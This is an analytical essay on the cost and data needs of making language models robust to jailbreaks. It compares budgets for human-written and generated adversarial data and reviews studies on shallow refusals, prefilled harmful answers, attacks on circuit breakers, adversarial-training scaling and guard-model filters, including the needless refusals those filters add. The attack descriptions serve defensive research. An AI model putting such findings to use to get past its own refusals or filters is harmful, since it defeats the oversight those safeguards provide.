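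Reusing public datasets takes some work. Lambert and colleagues traced each one's origins by hand, because many combine older datasets with unclear licences. They excluded ShareGPT, the kind of data used to train Vicuna, because the users who shared those conversations had not agreed to their use in training.

Rich companies reuse public data too. To train the model that scored Llama 2's answers for safety, Meta combined its own comparisons with the 43,966 in Anthropic's public harmlessness data. Bianchi and colleagues also used Anthropic's data, so Anthropic's modest spending in 2022 has benefited later projects.

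But small teams can reuse only what others publish. *WildTeaming at Scale* points out that frontier model developers keep their safety training data closed even when they release the weights. Gray Swan also keeps its benchmark prompts private to keep them out of training data, but this prevents anyone else from learning from them.

The computing for new safety experiments is cheap by comparison. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) took roughly 15 days on a workstation with four GPUs, or 1,440 GPU-hours, which would cost about $2,900 at $2 an hour. A single SFT run on a 4B model took an hour and a half. Larger models cost far more. The nine days of post-training for the 32B Olmo 3 Think cost around $440,000 if they used the whole cluster, and Ettinger and colleagues note that they ran each stage several times to find good settings.

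Published costs often exclude the data, though. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) compares safety training methods on a budget of 30 minutes on one GPU and lists the price of generating GPT-4o's answers separately. It lists zero for its own method, which needs no such answers, but that figure leaves out the cost of obtaining and translating the prompts.

### The cost of 100,000 examples

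No source prices helpfulness and adversarial data on the same terms, but a rough calculation can compare them. Suppose a team wants 100,000 examples, each with a request, a good response and a check. If a person earns $w$ an hour and spends $a$ hours finding a usable request, $r$ hours writing the response and $k$ hours checking, one example costs

$$w(a+r+k).$$

For examples written by people, the assumptions are:

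- The wage is $20 an hour, the hourly rate that Anthropic paid some of its crowdworkers.
- An ordinary request takes 6 minutes, since Anthropic's workers could finish at least ten conversations an hour.
- A response takes 6 minutes and a check takes 3. These two figures are guesses.
- Half of the adversarial examples are disguised harmful requests, and the other half are harmless lookalikes that take as long as ordinary requests.

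An ordinary example then costs $5. A harmful request costs the same if the team keeps every attempt, but more if it keeps only attacks that work. At the rates Meta's red-teamers achieved, an example with a working attack costs about $14 against the early model and $47 against the later one.

This estimate for generated examples assumes that each model call costs one cent. Lambert puts the cost of an AI preference label below that. An ordinary example takes three calls, one each to write the request, answer it and check the result. An example with a working attack takes three calls per attempt (to write the attack, try it on the target model and judge the answer), plus two calls in total to write and check the safe response. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports that its method needed an average of 2.8 attempts to break Vicuna-7B and 8.6 to break GPT-4.

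The last column adds a person who spends three minutes checking each generated example. For people, the weaker target is the early Llama-2-chat and the stronger is the later one. For the generator, the weaker target is Vicuna-7B and the stronger is GPT-4.

| 100,000 examples | Written by people | Generated | Generated, checked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | $500,000 | $3,000 | $103,000 |
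| Adversarial, every attempt kept | $500,000 | $3,000 | $103,000 |
| Adversarial, attacks must break a weaker target | $960,000 | $6,700 | $107,000 |
| Adversarial, attacks must break a stronger target | $2.6 million | $15,400 | $115,000 |

The claim that adversarial data is the expensive part holds up well when people write the data and the attacks have to work against a robust model. Those attacks cost over $2 million more than a helpfulness dataset of the same size. When a generator writes the data, adversarial data still costs about five times as much as helpfulness data, but the difference is only about $12,000. If a person then checks every example, adversarial data costs 12% more.

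The totals depend on the assumptions. Experts on weapons or hacking might charge $100 an hour, which would raise the largest figure to $13 million. The number of attempts against GPT-4 also counts only the requests where the method eventually succeeded, about 80% of them, so a team would waste some calls on the rest. Even with ten times as many calls, generation would still cost far less than human writing.

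Total cost also depends on the number of examples. The calculation uses 100,000 for each dataset, but Meta's experiment used nine times as much helpfulness data as safety data, and only 12% of Tülu 3's SFT examples are about safety. At those proportions, adversarial data would be the larger expense only if each example cost many times as much as a helpfulness example.

### Coverage, age and checking

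A cheap generator can still miss important attacks. *WildTeaming at Scale* measured this by using GPT-4 to count the distinct jailbreak tactics in prompts from several sources.

| Source of prompts | Prompts | Distinct tactics | Tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real chatbot users | 16,854 | 5,688 | 6.3 |
| PAIR, an automated attack | 400 | 162 | 4.6 |
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public data | 500 | 66 | 1.8 |

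Real users look 35 times as varied as the automated attack in the first two totals, mostly because their sample is larger. A larger sample of PAIR's prompts would contain more tactics too. Comparing tactics per prompt is fairer, and the users' lead is then much smaller.

More surprisingly, the automated attack PAIR used more than twice as many tactics as Anthropic's paid crowdworkers, with fewer prompts, so paying people doesn't guarantee variety. The crowdworkers may have used fewer tactics because they faced weaker models, which they could often break without much disguise.

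A company with a popular chatbot constantly receives jailbreak attempts from its users for free. A small team has to wait for someone to publish some, and this may hold it back more than its lack of money.

Generators also tend to produce repetitive data. To reduce repetition in their maths, coding and instruction data, Lambert and colleagues asked the model to write from the viewpoints of about 250,000 invented personas. Using personas to generate attacks would probably vary the topic and tone more than the method.

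Attack data becomes less useful as models improve. Each new version of Llama-2-chat resisted, on average, 90% of the prompts that had broken the previous version. Old attacks can still keep a model from forgetting what it has learned, but finding new weaknesses takes new attacks. Preference data also goes out of date. Meta collected it in weekly batches partly because the models that scored the chat model's answers became less accurate as the chat model changed.

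The cost of checking has fallen more slowly than that of any other part of the work. In the calculation, having people check every example costs several times as much as generating even the hardest dataset. A team can have people check a small sample instead, but it then relies on a model to label the rest, and automated judges make many mistakes on safety.

### Filters and repeated testing

Some safety costs continue no matter how good the training data is. A filter costs very little to build. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained many versions of a classifier that flags unsafe prompts and spent $88.60 in total on rented GPUs. A team can also download a finished filter such as Meta's Llama Guard 3.

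Running a guard model is a continuing expense. Llama Guard 3 has eight billion parameters, so having it read every request and answer takes about as much computation as running an 8B assistant. It adds only about 11% to the computation of a 70B assistant. The proportional increase is therefore largest for the small models that small teams usually release. The delay is shorter than these figures suggest, because models read text faster than they write it. Meta's Prompt Guard is about a hundredth the size of Llama Guard 3. It caught 97.5% of jailbreaks from an unfamiliar source and wrongly flagged 3.9% of other prompts, but it caught only 71.4% of the instructions hidden in outside material.

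Filters also make a system less helpful. On Meta's English tests, using Llama Guard 3 on both requests and answers cut Llama 3 405B's rule-breaking responses by 86% but doubled its needless refusals. Checking only the answers gave a better balance, with 75% fewer rule-breaking responses and 25% more needless refusals. For as long as the service runs, someone has to choose that balance, keep the filter up to date and review what it flags.

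Testing has to be repeated too, because every new version may have new weaknesses. Meta ran red-teaming exercises throughout Llama 3's development and built internal tests with more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability. Small teams mostly rely on automated judges and often have to pay for each call. In *Safety Mid-Training*, the judge's online service limited the speed of the safety tests, while ordinary benchmarks ran as fast as the model could produce answers.

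Evidence of robustness is more expensive than a score on a fixed test. To support a claim about the minimum cost of an attack, like the $14,000 in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a developer would have to search for attacks on a similar scale. The search would cost less for a small model because each query is cheaper, but the developer would need to repeat it for every release and whenever a new kind of attack appeared.

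## Why robustness might need more data than helpfulness

The price of adversarial data matters to the safety-lag hypothesis only if robustness needs more data, or more varied data, than helpfulness does. The argument that it does has four steps:

1. Tests score helpfulness on typical requests, but robustness on the worst request an attacker can find.
2. A base model already has most of the abilities of a good assistant, so a few examples are enough to bring them out.
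3. A few examples of refusals teach the model to refuse only familiar forms of harmful request.
4. Robustness therefore takes examples of many kinds of attack, with new ones as attackers change their methods, and these cost more.

This argument gives good reasons to expect robustness to be harder to achieve than chat quality, but it is less convincing on whether the extra work has to consist of collecting more attacks.

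### The average request and the worst one

Let $\ell(\theta,x)$ measure how badly a model with weights $\theta$ handles request $x$. Training for helpfulness looks for the weights with the lowest average over the requests that users typically send:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(\theta,x)\big].$$

Training for robustness looks for the lowest average over the worst forms of those requests, where $A$ is again the set of changes within the attacker's reach:

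$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{a\in A}\ell(\theta,a(x))\Big].$$

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses this second objective for images, where $A$ contains small changes to the pixels. For chat models, $A$ contains ways of disguising a request.

Suppose a harmful request has 10,000 possible forms and the model mishandles one of them. Its average error rate is 0.01%, but an attacker who finds that form succeeds every time. A developer who tests 1,000 forms at random has about a 10% chance of finding it. Real attackers can't search every form either, so the actual attack success rate usually lies between 0.01% and 100%.

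Robustness is difficult because a model must resist attacks while still answering harmless requests, including those that look like attacks. The worst-case objective alone doesn't imply that robustness takes more data, since a model can learn to refuse everything from very little.

### Whether a few examples are enough for helpfulness

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. They call this the superficial alignment hypothesis. To test it, they fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, three quarters of them from websites such as Stack Exchange. People rated the fine-tuned model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's on 43% of prompts, and as good as or better than Bard's on 58%.

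Only 13 of the 1,000 examples taught the model to refuse a harmful request, while the other 987 taught helpfulness. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. These results are hardly a fair basis for concluding that safety lags helpfulness, given how few examples taught safety. Bianchi and colleagues needed only 500 to 1,000 safety examples to make a smaller LLaMA refuse most direct harmful requests.

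Helpfulness also takes more data than LIMA suggests. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 maths examples. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of a set of school maths problems, and the maths version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to those problems, it picked the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time.

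Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling. Across maths, coding and other tasks, performance $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

$$P\propto D^{1/b},$$

so each doubling of the data multiplied the score by the same factor. A few examples are therefore enough for the style that chat leaderboards reward, but not for the harder parts of helpfulness. Some of the apparent safety lag may be a lag of everything difficult behind chat style.

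Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give the hypothesis a precise form. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$, given a model $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance with the model's help:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}.$$

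For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance, measured as an average score over typical inputs. If the score counted the worst form of each input instead, every program would score the same or lower, so the shortest successful program would be the same length or longer. How much longer, if at all, is unknown because the experiments covered maths, translation and instruction following but no attacks.

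### Refusals that change only the first words

A model can learn to refuse without learning much about harm. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions of safety-trained models and their base models at each token of harmful answers. The predictions differed a lot at the first few tokens and much less after that.

The reason is easiest to see by splitting up the probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$:

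$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1).$$

Here $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Training can bring the product close to zero by lowering only the first factor, which leaves the model just as likely to continue a harmful answer once one has begun. Base models can already continue a refusal. The Llama 2 7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot".

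Two later theoretical papers, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), trace this to the training signal, which is strong at the first tokens of an answer and fades after them. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest well, so the later tokens add little training signal.

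Qi and colleagues found that they could deepen Llama-2-7B-chat's safety training with 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. They trained the model on these along with ordinary requests to preserve its helpfulness.

| Type of attack | Set of requests | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the answer's opening | HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for added text | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
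| Automated search for added text | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed sampling settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The first row is the least surprising because the new examples closely resemble that attack. The other rows suggest a broader benefit, but none of these attacks disguises the request in natural language. A model can also fail because it doesn't recognise a disguised request as harmful, and deeper refusals may not help with that.

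These results support the claim that ordinary refusal training covers only familiar cases, but they don't show that fixing this takes a lot more data. Meta collected over a million human comparisons for Llama-2-chat, but its refusals were still shallow. People don't naturally write answers that begin to comply and then refuse, so another million comparisons of the same kind would probably have helped less than the 256 new examples.

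Fine-tuning can also easily remove shallow refusals, which matters to small teams that build on a finished assistant. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on harmless dialogue summaries raised its ASR on direct requests from 1.5% to 23.4%. When Qi and colleagues limited how much fine-tuning could change the model's predictions for the first five tokens, the ASR rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good. Gemma 7B lost almost no safety in the same test without the limit.

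### When robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness can need far more data than ordinary accuracy, even for a very simple problem. Each data point has $d$ numerical features and belongs to one of two classes, whose averages are $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The entries of $\theta$ are typically about 1 in size, but each feature carries random noise of size about $d^{1/4}$. A simple classifier flips the sign of the labelled examples from the second class, averages all the examples to get a list of weights $w$, and then classifies a new point $x$ by the sign of $w\cdot x$.

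One example is enough for 99% accuracy, because the noise in thousands of features mostly cancels out. An attacker who can shift every feature by $\varepsilon$ chooses each shift to do harm, so the shifts add up:

$$\text{damage}=\varepsilon\,(|w_1|+\dots+|w_d|).$$

With $n$ examples, the noise in each weight shrinks to about $d^{1/4}/\sqrt n$, so while noise dominates the weights, the damage is about $\varepsilon d^{5/4}/\sqrt n$. The classifier's safety margin is about $d$. Keeping the damage below the margin therefore takes roughly

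$$n\ge\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

examples. With 10,000 features and a fixed $\varepsilon$, the number of examples grows by a factor of about 100, ignoring constants. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning method can do much better on this problem.

The strongest evidence against generalizing this result comes from the same paper. In a second problem, every feature is either +1 or −1. Rounding each feature to the nearer value before classifying removes the attacker's small shifts, so one example is again enough. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) likewise reports that the extra data needed depends on how the data is distributed.

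These theorems don't give the number of jailbreak examples a model would need, since disguising a request is very different from shifting numbers slightly. But they do show that the argument depends on whether a model has some equivalent of rounding, which would strip away a disguise before the model decided how to respond. If a model had this, robustness might need little more data than direct refusals do.

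*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses 830 to 1,330 examples to train a model to respond to a disguised request as it already responds to the plain one. A follow-up, *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), uses 100 harmful prompts and their disguised versions.

### Checking the answer instead of the request

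In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead have their models write a short summary of the answer they would give and check it against a safety policy before replying. The answer usually reveals the intent of a request even when the wording disguises it.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 80,000 examples in this format and compared it with the same model trained on all 262,000 WildJailbreak examples. Averaged over direct requests and seven kinds of attack, the model gave unsafe answers 49.9% of the time before either training, 28.3% after training on WildJailbreak, and 9.5% after training on the new format. Training on 63,000 WildJailbreak prompts answered in the new format also led to fewer unsafe answers than training on the full WildJailbreak set, so the format of the answers mattered more than the number of examples.

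In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, 500 examples worked about as well as all 80,000. That test included only direct requests and three attacks that don't adapt to the model, so it can't show that 500 examples are enough against a persistent attacker. Adding three more kinds of attack to the WildJailbreak prompts made the model more resistant to two kinds it had never seen, though the broader set also had more examples.

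On two of the attacks, the finished 8B model gave unsafe answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 10.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 57.0% for GPT-4.1. It also refused fewer harmless requests than either. Cao and colleagues work partly at ByteDance and started from Meta's finished assistant, but they used only eight GPUs and generated their data with open-weight models.

### What the scaling study found

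*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough measurements of what robustness requires. Most of its models are classifiers, which choose between two labels instead of writing an answer. The six classification tasks were detecting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, choosing the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, choosing the more harmless of two, checking whether two passwords match, and deciding which of two words is longer.

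The experiments used ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Each model first learned its classification task from 20,000 ordinary examples. The attacks then added text to an input to make the model choose the wrong label.

Without adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably more robust. On film reviews, an automated attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about a fiftieth of the size.

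In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked 200 more examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and to below 5% with more. Accuracy on ordinary inputs mostly stayed the same or improved.

After five rounds, the pool held only 1,000 attacked examples, a twentieth of the number of ordinary examples used to teach the task. Resisting a known attack evidently doesn't need more data than learning the task. The main burden was the computing needed to find the attacks and train on them. Large models needed more of it than small ones, though they needed fewer examples.

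Howe and colleagues also measured how much computing an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of inputs. If $D$ is the computing spent on adversarial training and $A$ the attacker's computing per input, their results roughly follow

$$A\propto D^{s},\qquad s<1,$$

at every model size they studied. With an invented value of $s=0.5$, a developer who spends four times as much only doubles the attacker's cost. This describes how the two costs grow, not which is larger, and a developer pays for training once while an attacker pays for every input. Larger models also made attacks more expensive relative to defence. If that trend continued, defence could eventually have the advantage, though small teams, with their small models, would benefit least.

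Protection carried over to a weaker automated search. Larger models also kept most of their protection when the attacker put the added text in a slightly different place, but no model reliably did when the place was very different. So the study is much stronger evidence that robustness needs varied attacks than that it needs large amounts of data.

### From classifiers to chat models

An attack on a classifier succeeds as soon as the classifier picks the wrong label, while a jailbreak succeeds only if the chat model writes a whole harmful answer and a judge recognises it. There are also many more ways to disguise a harmful request than there are short additions to an email. The study's only chat results come from Qwen2.5 assistants, where larger models were more robust. Howe and colleagues think this is because these models had already had safety training, but they didn't apply their own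 adversarial training to any chat model.

The general pattern probably carries over. ReSI's training in rounds also protected chat models much better against familiar attacks than against an unfamiliar adaptive one. The exact rates and slopes are much less likely to carry over.

The results apply most directly to filters, since these are usually classifiers. *Rapid Response* (2024) suggests that keeping a filter up to date can take very little data. Its method takes a few examples of a new jailbreak, generates many similar ones, and retrains a guard model on them. This made those jailbreaks and related ones succeed much less often, with a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests. But it works only where a host controls the filter and can see the attacks.

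Generated data can also have gaps that are hard to notice when the dataset is large. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes how a generator drops harmful prompts for which it can't produce an acceptable refusal, and how the data can end up with few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The dropped prompts may well be the most useful ones for training.

### Training internal representations

Circuit breakers remove the need to collect attacks. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) assumes that requests disguised in many different ways lead to the same few kinds of harmful answer. The method therefore uses harmful answers as training data to change the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while it processes text.

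Let $r_h$ and $r_h'$ be the representations of a harmful text before and after training, and $r_b$ and $r_b'$ those of a harmless one. The training minimises

$$c_1\max\big(0,\cos(r_h,r_h')\big)+c_2\,\lVert r_b-r_b'\rVert.$$

The first term makes the new representation of harmful text as unrelated as possible to the old one, so when the model starts to write something harmful, its output becomes incoherent. The second term keeps the model's processing of harmless text the same. The weights $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the balance between the two terms.

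The ASRs below are averages over direct requests and nine kinds of attack:

| Model | MT-Bench | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 7.60 | 76.7% |
| Mistral 7B with adversarial training (R2D2) | 6.00 | 31.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 with circuit breakers | 7.53 | 9.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 8.05 | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct with circuit breakers | 8.00 | 3.8% |

R2D2 looks worse here partly because it never went through DPO. Even so, if the circuit-breaker results held up, robustness training would need to cover a wide range of harmful answers but not a wide range of attacks, which are much harder to list.

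Circuit breakers held up only partly. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) reported a 100% attack success rate against them, using an attack that needs access to the model's weights. Anyone with that access could also remove the refusals by fine-tuning, so the result matters less for ordinary jailbreaks, but it shows that the model still had the harmful abilities.

*AnchorRep* (2026) also found that the released Llama 3 version scored 0.76 points higher on MT-Bench than the original model, while a version retrained with the official recipe scored 0.18 points lower. The loss in helpfulness is still small, but the released model isn't a reliable guide to what a small team would get from the recipe.

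The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that adversarial training can overfit to the attacks used in training, and that circuit breakers may still be vulnerable to attacks designed to bypass them. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) simulates the internal states of a jailbroken model during training, so it needs no labelled jailbreaks.

### Rival explanations

The cheap models of 2023 may have been less safe simply because their developers, unlike Tülu 3's, weren't trying to make them safe. This explains the 2023 gap well, but it doesn't explain why Tülu 3 is still fairly easy to jailbreak.

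Chat leaderboards give developers little reason to improve robustness. Qi and colleagues note that AlpacaEval's official leaderboard runs Llama-2-chat without Meta's safety instructions. A developer who adds those instructions may get a lower score and no credit for the protection.

If refusals lower chat scores, developers face a trade-off. Most of the evidence suggests it is small at worst. WildJailbreak data left chat scores about the same, and Qi and colleagues' extra training lowered the AlpacaEval win rate only from 51.8% to 49.5%. There may be losses outside chat, since the average score of Cao and colleagues' model on maths, coding and knowledge tests fell from 61.9% to 59.8%.

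Filters probably account for part of closed models' lead, but they can't explain the differences among open-weight models that testers ran without them.

*SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, offers some evidence for the data explanation. It fine-tuned two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, directly on HarmBench. They became more robust but stayed far behind newer models, which *SoK* attributes to the newer models' better data, multiple stages of safety training, and red-teaming. Newer models differ in many other ways too, so the experiment mainly rules out the idea that they had just memorised HarmBench.

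Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness needs broad data | With the number of examples fixed, adding kinds of attack lowers ASR on unfamiliar attacks | A model trained on few kinds of attack does equally well |
| Small teams don't aim at safety | A small team that makes robustness its main goal matches proprietary models | The team falls far short despite trying |
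| Leaderboards don't reward safety | Models become more robust after a popular leaderboard adds jailbreaks, with no increase in budgets | Robustness doesn't change |
| Refusals lower chat scores | Chat scores fall as ASR falls, at the same rate of over-refusal | Chat scores stay level |
| Closed models rely on filters | Their lead disappears when their owners switch the filters off | The lead remains |

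Several of these explanations could be true at once. Lack of broad data and lack of effort are the hardest to separate, because a team that starts to care about safety usually also starts using broader data. The most useful test would be for a small team to train at least two versions of a base model with robustness as the main goal, one using only a few kinds of attack in its training data and the other using many. The team would record everything it spends and let outsiders attack both versions adaptively. If both were robust, the problem was probably a lack of effort. If only the version trained on many kinds of attack was robust, the team could work out from its records how much the broader data had cost.
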